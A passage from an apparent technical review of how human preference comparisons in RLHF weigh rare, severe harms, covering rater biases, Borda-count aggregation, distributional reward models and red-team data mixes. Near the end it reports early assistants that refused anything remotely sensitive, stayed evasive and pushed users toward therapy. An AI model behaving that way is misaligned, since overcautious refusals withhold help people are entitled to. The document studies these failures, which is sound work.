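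Raters can be asked about likelihood separately, though they don't necessarily give good answers. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 harms that AI applications might cause, with three raters for each harm. They rated how much they agreed that the harm was likely and that it was severe. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which are both very low. Raters found likelihood no harder to agree on than severity, so these results give little reason to ask only about severity.

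### What raters respond to

Li, Mire and colleagues also found that prompts involving direct and immediate dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, had higher harm ratings, while those involving psychological and social harms had lower ones. This is roughly what one would expect if raters respond to how easily they can picture a harm, or if the direct dangers are worse or more likely than the other harms. The prompts came with no independent estimate of likelihood, so the data can't separate these explanations.

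Raters may also picture someone more vulnerable than themselves. In the image-safety study *Just a strange pic* (2025), 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 11% did the opposite. The higher scores can be reasonable, because "others" covers many people, and an image is more likely to upset at least one of them than to upset the rater. If raters aren't told whether to consider one typical reader or everyone who might see an output, they can justify very different answers.

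*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against probability neglect. The researchers built a system in which language models list the possible effects of answering a prompt and mark each effect's likelihood, severity and immediacy. They fitted weights to these marks so that the total would predict whether a prompt was labelled harmful or benign, using 250 prompts of each kind. Effects of low likelihood received almost no weight. Severity made little difference, except that minor effects also received almost no weight.

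This would be close to the reverse of probability neglect if those labels reflected ordinary human judgement. But the prompts came from a synthetic dataset that contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, and language models supplied the likelihoods. The result shows that a safety label can depend on likelihood, but it provides little evidence about whether a person choosing between two outputs considers it.

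### When the wording changes

A rater who goes by whether a harm comes to mind should be sensitive to wording, since some words bring a harm to mind more readily than others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched the PluriHarms ratings for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three:

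| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Share of raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Changes in the average score matter more for training than changes by individual raters, such as the one who gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. On the app question, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the average hardly changed. These changes could cancel out in a reward model trained on many such ratings. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more ratings would not remove this drop.

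Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a phrase about ignoring alarms may frighten raters more than one about suppressing an automatic shutdown. That is plausible, but a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt asks for a rapid rise in reactivity and the second asks for more power, so a careful rater might think the first is more likely to come from someone planning an accident. If so, part of the 15-point gap would come from raters considering likelihood.

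They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The wording shifted the average rating by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of them. An average shift that large is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only two participants (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more. The survey adds little to the PluriHarms result.

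Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters whose scores were more consistent within a theme, such as self-harm, rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful overall. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers treat consistency as a sign that a rater holds a real preference, but they measure it by comparing the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. Someone who gave every prompt about self-harm a 90, however unlikely the harm, would look very consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour those who neglect probability, although nobody has checked whether it does.

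### Unstable choices and strained raters

Some ratings are unstable for no apparent reason. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in another dataset who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Explaining this does not require a theory of risk, and many odd ratings have nothing to do with fear.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters show choice blindness, psychologists' term for people failing to notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some participants praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

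This makes raters' explanations poor evidence of whether they considered likelihood. A rater who says "I thought misuse was unlikely" may have made up that reason afterward. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, though. Participants saw only one response on the page and had to rely on memory, and the texts were unfamiliar and often mattered little to them. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Raters might likewise remember a choice better when an output has frightened them.

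Wu also measured how much unstable choices damage a reward model. For a small model, randomly flipping about 16% of the preference labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs. For a larger model, it took about 33%. Flipping the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Comparisons between a useful answer and a cautious refusal may often have narrow gaps.

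A rater's working conditions could have a more systematic effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing or stressful work shifts what raters prefer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that calm raters prefer a refusal 40% of the time and strained raters 80% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, refusals win 52% of comparisons overall, which reverses the calm raters' majority preference.

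There is a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has carried it out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from people who rank ordinary outputs. Their main prediction is about emotionally intense, validating responses, not caution. Strain might make harms come to mind more easily, but it might equally numb raters to them. The closest evidence comes from the PluriHarms study, in which people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. However, that study compared different people, and all the personal traits it measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

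### Judging a whole conversation or agent run

Raters who compare long conversations or agent runs have to reduce many events to one verdict. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake once in 1,000 steps, a 50-turn conversation has about a 5% chance of containing it, and a 500-step agent run has a 39% chance. If a single mistake settles the verdict, a fault in 0.1% of steps decides 39% of the judgements of those runs. That is reasonable if the mistake deletes a customer's records, but excessive if it is a clumsy sentence.

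Luck can produce the opposite error. Suppose an agent saves 10 minutes by updating a database without making a backup, but one time in 500 this destroys work that takes 20,000 minutes to replace. The expected loss is 40 minutes, which is more than the 10 saved, so skipping the backup is a bad decision. But in 499 runs out of 500, nothing goes wrong and the agent finishes sooner than one that makes a backup, so a rater who judges by results will usually prefer it.

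Psychologists call this outcome bias. In a 1988 paper, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described other people's decisions, many of them medical, and asked participants how good each one was. Participants rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker couldn't have known the result.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two ways in which people might compare stretches of behaviour. One is by partial return, the total reward collected during the stretch. The other is by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. For a single step, regret is

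$$\text{regret} = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Here *V\** is the expected total reward from situation *s* if the agent makes the best possible decision at every step. *Q\** is the expected total if the agent first takes action *a* and then makes the best possible decisions. In the database example, making a backup counts as 0. Skipping it has an expected value of 10 − 40 = −30 minutes. The regret is therefore 30 whether or not the data survives, while the partial return is +10 if it survives and −19,990 if it doesn't.

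Most reward learning has assumed that people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that this assumption gives strange results, such as approving of someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins. They also compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has a higher partial return because it has lost nothing yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

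When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people watching a simple simulated world, regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. This suggests that raters consider where behaviour is heading as well as what has happened so far. But each action in that world always had the same result, so the study doesn't show that people see past a lucky outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. Later work, including *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), explores steering raters towards a chosen model.

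Raters who judge agents also have to guess the failure rate. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) compare a car that takes a short road along a cliff edge and arrives safely with one that takes a longer road away from the cliff. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a model trained to copy that car may drive less well and go over the edge. The right preference therefore depends on how often the trained model will slip, which is hard to estimate from one successful drive.

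They make the same point with a simpler choice, where a safe action earns 0 and a risky one leads to a second decision that wins or loses 10. The risky action is worth 8 on average if the trained agent makes the second decision correctly 90% of the time, but −2 if it does so only 40% of the time. In an experiment with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Raters therefore don't entirely ignore the chance that an agent will fail. But the researchers changed people's beliefs about skill, not the stated probability of a frightening outcome, so the experiment doesn't test whether dread would make people neglect that probability.

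### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested raters of AI outputs for probability neglect. Such an experiment would keep the output and the possible harm the same, change only how likely the harm was, and measure whether the raters' choices changed.

Researchers who study cognitive bias in human feedback have mostly not studied probability neglect. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained models on preferences in which the biased answer usually won, and used an AI grader to give suspect preferences less weight. One of their two test sets covers eight biases, including the base-rate fallacy (ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case), but not probability neglect. They also created the biased preferences themselves, so their results concern how to correct a known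 bias and don't measure how often real raters show it.

Outside researchers can't easily look for probability neglect in real training data either. According to Lambert, no openly released model as of 2026 comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Even with complete data, researchers would need an independent estimate of how likely each harm was.

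## What comparing two outputs does to rare, severe failures

A comparison records only a win or a loss, so even a rater who judged the likelihood and severity of every harm correctly could pass on only part of that judgement. The record can be the same whether an output lost because of a dangerous mistake or a clumsy sentence.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which two models answer the same three prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. The second writes slightly better answers to the other two, which is worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is ahead by 99.6 units overall.

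In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two outputs' scores depends on how often raters choose each one. But agreement among raters is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so both gaps come out about equally large. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two outputs, so a developer can't observe how often raters would agree about them.

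### How the reward model averages over contexts

Raters often disagree because they are thinking of different things. The usual dose of a painkiller may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another with liver disease, and one rater may think of overdoses while another doesn't. The reward model receives only the prompt and the output. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but does not reach the reward model. They worked out what happens to the scores when an output's value depends on hidden context.

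They proved that the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *n* is the number of options, and an output has an even chance against itself. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate must equal its average win rate in the data. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score.

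The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency of the method and does not predict any particular model's scores.

Ranking by Borda count can go wrong even when most raters favour the best output. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

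| Output | Value | Expected value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | always 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time and has the highest expected value. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, so Y gets the highest score. If the developer removed Z from the data, X would come first. How two outputs rank can therefore depend on which other outputs raters compared them with.

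### One disaster in a hundred contexts

Suppose output A is worth +1 in 99% of contexts and −1,000 in the other 1%, while output B, perhaps a refusal, is always worth 0. A's expected value is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so B is the better choice. But if each rater knows which context applies to them and judges only that one, as a patient might when asking about their own medicine, raters will choose A 99% of the time. The fitted reward model will then score A higher than B by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 points. With β at 1, training on those scores would move a policy from choosing A half the time to choosing it about 99% of the time.

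Now let every rater picture the disaster, whatever its odds. B wins every comparison. No finite gap fits a 100% win rate, so B's lead keeps growing until training stops or a limit on the scores holds it back. The size of the harm still leaves no trace in the data, and now the odds leave none either:

| Loss in a disaster | Chance of disaster | A's expected value | Raters judge their own context | Every rater pictures the disaster |
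|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | +0.89 | A wins 99% | B wins 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −9.01 | A wins 99% | B wins 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | −9,999 | A wins 99% | B wins 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | +0.90 | A wins 99.99% | B wins 100% |

Raters who judge their own context get the two middle rows wrong, and raters who always picture the disaster get the other two wrong, so comparisons can err in either direction. Comparisons would give the right order in every row if each rater worked out A's expected value before choosing, but probability neglect disrupts that calculation.

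A real group would probably include both kinds of rater. If a share *q* of them pictures the disaster and the rest judge their own context, A wins 0.99 × (1 − *q*) of the comparisons. The fitted score is higher for A until *q* reaches about 49.5%, and higher for B beyond that. The outcome depends on how many raters thought of the disaster, which may have little to do with how bad or how likely it is.

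### Percentiles instead of amounts

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derived a second formula for the Borda count, which shows why extreme values matter so little:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over contexts } z \text{ of } F_z\big(v(a,z)\big)$$

Here *v*(*a*,*z*) is the value of output *a* in context *z*, and *F* converts that value into a percentile among all outputs in the same context. Expected value averages the values, while the Borda count averages the percentiles.

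A percentile can't fall below zero, so a context that arises 1% of the time can lower an output's Borda count by at most 0.01, however terrible the result. If the options' values are roughly normally distributed, an output that drops from average to one standard deviation below loses 34 percentile points. It loses about 2 points when it drops from two standard deviations below to three, and about 0.1 when it drops from three to thirty. The same thing happens at the top of the range, so very good results also count for less than they should.

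The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one output to another, which can be a serious fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Their choices train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and the Borda count does limit those people's influence well.

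A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general. Suppose one output is always worth 0, and another is worth +3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest, for an average of +1. Now suppose the second output is worth +1 and −3 instead, for an average of −1. Raters split evenly in both cases, so a method that uses only their choices must rank the outputs the same way both times and get at least one case wrong. Giving some labels less weight, as Horter and colleagues did with simulated biased labels, doesn't help with this because the labels don't record how much better one output is than the other.

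Comparisons rank outputs by expected value under certain conditions. Hidden context makes each output's value vary around its expected value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking is correct if this variation is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for all of them, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. Two competent summaries of a news article might come close to meeting these conditions, since raters differ mainly in taste. A useful answer and a refusal usually won't, because the answer carries a small chance of a large loss and the refusal doesn't. The ranking might still be correct in such a case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

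### Can inconsistent choices reveal how much is at stake?

One reply is that raters' mistakes carry information about how much better one output is than another, because people choose almost at random when two outputs are nearly equal and reliably when the difference is large. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) partly agree. If one person compared the same outputs many times and behaved as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the choices would reveal how much that person valued each output. But this inference becomes unreliable when many people each contribute only a few comparisons, which is how developers normally collect them.

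Random errors improve the result in the A and B example, but only because they make it possible to tell that the gain from A is small. Suppose raters judge their own context but choose with Bradley–Terry noise. A rater who stands to gain 1 unit from A picks it 73% of the time, and one who stands to lose 1,000 practically always picks B. A now wins 72% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks from 4.6 points to about 1. But a rater who stood to lose only 10 units would also pick B more than 99.99% of the time, so the data would look the same whether the loss was 10 units or 1,000.

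Gölz and colleagues also calculated how much the lost information can reduce average value. They assumed that every output has a value between 0 and 1 and that each person makes one comparison. If people are consistent enough to choose a perfect output over a worthless one 99.995% of the time, no training method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average value available. This is a worst case, and results on ordinary data may be far better. The calculation also leaves out losses of 1,000 units, since no output can be worth less than 0.

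### Precautions lose most comparisons

A precaution, such as the database backup, usually has a small downside every time and occasionally prevents a large loss. If raters judge by results, the agent that skips the backup gets a fitted score 6.2 points higher than the agent that makes it.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, studied this problem in a model's reasoning. They proved that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a poor choice of strategy, and that the possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies available to the model. A strategy that does fairly well everywhere can lose most individual comparisons and still be the best one to adopt.

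They then tested for this effect on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one of which went back over its earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with the InstructGPT labelling instructions and with a brief request to pick the better response.

Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test covers only cases where rechecking was unnecessary. Rechecking would have won some comparisons if the test had included questions that the direct approach got wrong. But if such questions are rare, those wins will be rare too, however much each one matters.

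Reward models also tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. These results may reflect a preference for confident prose more than anything about risk, but they suggest that reward models don't favour every kind of caution, even if raters favour refusals.

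### Scoring an output by its worst contexts

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. One version gives each output a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both to fit how often the output wins. Another version spreads probability over ten score levels. An output's range should widen when raters disagree about it in ways the text doesn't explain.

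A developer can then train the policy on the low end of the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that an output exceeds in 99% of contexts. They tested it on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, with no label to show the reward model which question the rater had answered. The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and measured how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one:

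| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

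The best low-quantile score cut failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, and both versions did worse than the standard model until the researchers switched to the low quantile.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary training. Most prompts in the original harmlessness set were red-team prompts, so the prompts revealed which question the rater had answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. This hid the context, but it also created much of the conflict that their method handled.

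Using the low quantile doesn't recover the size of a harm either. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and B's score has no spread. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, A's mean must be 2.33 of its standard deviations above B's score. That puts A's 0.01 quantile level with B's score, so B wins once slightly more than 1% of contexts favour it. The rule in effect gives any minority above 1% a veto, whether its members would lose 1,000 units or 2.

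It also cannot correct an error that all raters share. If they all picture the same unlikely disaster, they all choose B. Their choices then contain no disagreement that could reveal the error, so the reward model still wrongly scores B higher.

### Fewer distinctions among bad outputs

Comparisons may also leave a reward model less able to distinguish a bad output from a catastrophic one. During training, each comparison pushes two scores apart by an amount proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice. At a gap of 5 points that probability is 0.7%, and at 10 points it is 0.005%. Once a good answer scores far above both a clumsy one and a lethal one, more comparisons with good answers do almost nothing to establish which of the other two is worse. The reward model would need direct comparisons between the two bad answers, but a well-behaved language model seldom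 produces such a pair.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a pattern that fits this. They used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers were every token in each model's vocabulary (every word, word fragment or symbol it can process), about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others.

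In all ten models, most tokens had similar, low scores, and a few scored much higher. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative English words are. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones, so the models distinguished "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "dreadful".

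When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern tended to reverse, and scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words. The reversal was less consistent, appearing in only five of the ten models. Because a negative word is a good answer to that question, both results suggest that reward models are more sensitive to differences among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones.

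Christian and colleagues suggest that the question raters are asked may be partly responsible. Developers usually ask which response is better, not which is worse, although Anthropic had its red-team workers pick the more harmful one. In research on human choice, people give more weight to attractions when deciding which of two holidays to take, and more to drawbacks when deciding which to cancel. A rater looking for the better response might likewise pay less attention to how bad the other one is.

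This explanation is plausible but untested, since Christian and colleagues studied finished reward models and did not train any on answers to "which is worse?" They mention a more benign explanation, that a reward model needs its sharpest distinctions among high-scoring outputs because training steers the policy towards them. Even those distinctions may be less useful than they look, since according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, and training on those differences is harmful.

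Christian and colleagues also compared the models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items and say which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million comparisons by about 12,500 people. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Most of the models placed the Holocaust, which came last in the human ranking, well above the bottom. But the website's visitors were also asked which item was higher, so the bottom of the human ranking may be imprecise too.

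For the same reason, a developer shouldn't read a very low score as a measure of great harm. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains that the scale of reward scores is arbitrary, and that the gap between the scores of a chosen and a rejected response indicates one model's confidence. That gap isn't comparable across models, and it doesn't measure harms such as injuries or lost hours.

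### When graded ratings do better, and what they cost

If raters gave each output a number, the reward model could learn directly how good or bad each output is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to these ratings by least squares recovers each output's expected value, because the average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the ratings. In the A and B example, A's 99 ratings of +1 and one of −1,000 average −9.01, so B correctly receives the higher score.

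This works only if the scale goes low enough to reflect how bad the disaster is. Suppose raters use a scale from 0 to 100 and give B a 50 and A a 51 in the usual contexts. In the disastrous 1% of contexts, they give A a 0, the lowest possible score. A still averages 50.49 and wins. A five-point scale has even less range, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that the steps on such scales have no fixed meaning, since a 1 out of 5 isn't five times worse than a 5.

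One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one test, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on only which response won.

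Whitfill and Slocum then trained a chatbot on the real data, with and without the amounts. Using the amounts barely changed how often it favoured the preferred response (51.6% against 51.1%), but the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when they weighted each case by what raters would pay. The chatbot trained on amounts did worse on matters of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This tradeoff is desirable, but the responses differed in everyday ways and the experiment did not test rare disasters.

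Extra time doesn't seem to be the main drawback of replacing simple comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 455 seconds to mark the good and bad passages in two responses and 419 seconds to choose between them, since reading took most of the time either way. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing was not significantly faster than rating for a simple task.

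However, graded ratings are less consistent than comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them from 1 to 5. Agreement among the experts (where 1 is perfect) was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on scores. Part of the problem is that people use the same scale differently. Harm ratings are also noisy. In the PluriHarms data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the difference between a rater's scores for two paired prompts had a standard deviation of about 15 points out of 100, so it takes about 225 ratings to measure an average difference to within a standard error of one point.

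A developer can combine the two methods, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues did when they used comparisons to put the paintings in order and the ratings that experts agreed on to fix the scale. A developer can also ask raters how much better one response is, in steps such as "slightly" and "much". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to fit reward models to such answers. The top step has no upper limit, though, so "much better" could still cover both a missing paragraph and a fatal dose. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of graded judgements to many comparisons removes most of the worst-case loss. Raters might supply these judgements just by flagging especially poor responses.

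Graded ratings create a new problem if some raters neglect probability. Suppose the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, so that A is worth +0.90 and is the better output. If 1% of raters ignore how unlikely the disaster is and give A −1,000, while the rest give it +1, the average is again −9.01 and B is rated higher. Comparisons would favor A, because the alarmed raters would have only 1% of the votes. The ratings are identical to those from a group in which A really is disastrous in 1% of contexts, so averaging more of them can't distinguish the two cases. Asking raters what they would pay doesn't avoid this, since the people who were asked that kind of question about arsenic poisoning offered similar sums to remove very different risks.

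## How the choice of safety data sets the weight of rare failures

A reward model learns only from the comparisons the developer gives it, so what it learns depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the raters' judgement. Suppose a kind of failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 real uses, but prompts that provoke it make up 30% of the training set. The failure then appears 3,000 times as often in training as in use. Developers oversample such failures on purpose, which gives them extra weight even if no rater neglects probability.

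### Why developers oversample failures

If a developer drew 100,000 prompts at random from real use, only about 10 would provoke the failure. It would be hard to train a reward model to recognize the failure across different topics and phrasings from 10 examples. If such prompts made up 30% of the data, there would be 30,000 examples.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) expresses this as an upper limit on a reward model's error on rare inputs. One part of the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, so going from 10 to 30,000 examples makes it about 55 times smaller. Another part depends on how differently the model processes rare and common inputs, and more examples don't reduce it. The position paper has no experiments, so it gives a reason to expect oversampling to help but doesn't measure by how much.

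Medical students study rare diseases for much the same reason. But a doctor who forgot how rare they are would diagnose them too often, and a model can make the same mistake.

The standard correction is reweighting, in which the developer multiplies each example's contribution to the loss by its prompt type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the training data. Here, each failure prompt gets a weight of 1/3,000 and every other prompt about 1.4. The reward model still trains on all 30,000 failures, but the average loss now reflects how often they occur in real use.

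Without reweighting, each real occurrence of the failure counts about 4,300 times as much as an ordinary prompt. This can be appropriate, because reweighting would make an answer recommending a fatal dose count no more than one with a clumsy sentence. If the expected harm from the failure is about 4,300 times that of an ordinary mistake, oversampling gives it roughly the right weight. But a developer who sets the share for other reasons, such as how many red-team prompts workers can write in a month, would get the right weight only by luck.

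### When harmless prompts look like harmful ones

The share of failure prompts would make little difference to a model that could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because it could learn separate rules for each. The trouble starts when they look alike. Say an alarming word appears in 1 of 10 prompts that provoke the failure and in 1 of 1,000 other prompts:

| Where the prompts come from | Share that provoke the failure | Share among prompts with the alarming word |
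|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.01% | 1% |
| Training set | 30% | 98% |

A reward model that relied on this word would learn to favour refusals, although 99% of the real requests containing it are harmless. Even if the raters judged every prompt perfectly, the data alone would produce this version of the base-rate fallacy. Reweighting the data to match real requests would lower the harmful share of prompts containing the word from 98% to 1%.

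The extra refusals are justified only if they prevent enough harm. In a million real uses, about 1,000 harmless prompts and 10 dangerous ones would contain the word. If a useful answer is worth 1 unit, refusing every prompt that contains it loses 1,000 units of value. The harm prevented outweighs that loss only if answering a dangerous prompt does more than 100 units of expected harm.

More capable models seem to be less affected by an uneven mix of helpfulness and red-team data. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-team. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. But the larger the model, the less the exact proportions mattered. In another test, they gave the red-team comparisons ten times their normal weight. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for their smallest model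 (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for their largest (52 billion).

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the data mix may matter less today than it did in 2022, at least when the user's intent is clear from the prompt. A larger model doesn't help as much with the painkiller question, because a worried parent and someone planning an overdose can type the same words.

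### What red-team data taught an early assistant

In Bai and colleagues' first dataset, 42,000 of the 86,000 comparisons came from red-teaming. Later additions were nearly all about helpfulness, so the red-team share fell to 27% of 162,000 comparisons.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic gathered this kind of data. The interface told workers to "make the AI behave badly", and the researchers encouraged them to pick topics within their own risk tolerance. The topics therefore reflect what workers could think of and were comfortable with. The researchers also asked how harmful the responses were and how easily someone could act on them. The second question comes fairly close to asking how likely harm is, but the researchers saw no clear signal in the answers and didn't report them.

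Earlier in the project, many of the policies Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can score very well on a red-team prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

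The way they collected the data made this worse. Red-team workers always chose the more harmful response, which steered conversations towards bad behaviour, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, attributes the evasiveness to the workers, who rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. After one objectionable question, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. But this doesn't show that the workers neglected probability. Refusing to help with a bank robbery is usually the less harmful response, and a rater who judged likelihood perfectly would also rate it that way. The mistake came when the model applied the same preference to people who were merely upset.

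Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training. In effect, they reduced the weight of rare failures without asking anyone to rate differently.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly Anthropic's published comparisons can shape a reward model. They compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained with this data and one without it. After adjusting for other features such as eloquence, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the version without the data and 2.09 points higher in the version with it. The version trained with the data still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for the other. The study shows that the data had a large effect, but we can't judge from it whether a 2.09-point bonus is too big, because nobody estimated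 how likely the harms were.

### A safety score that overrides helpfulness

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a different method. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Training then used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw out an unsafe response or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

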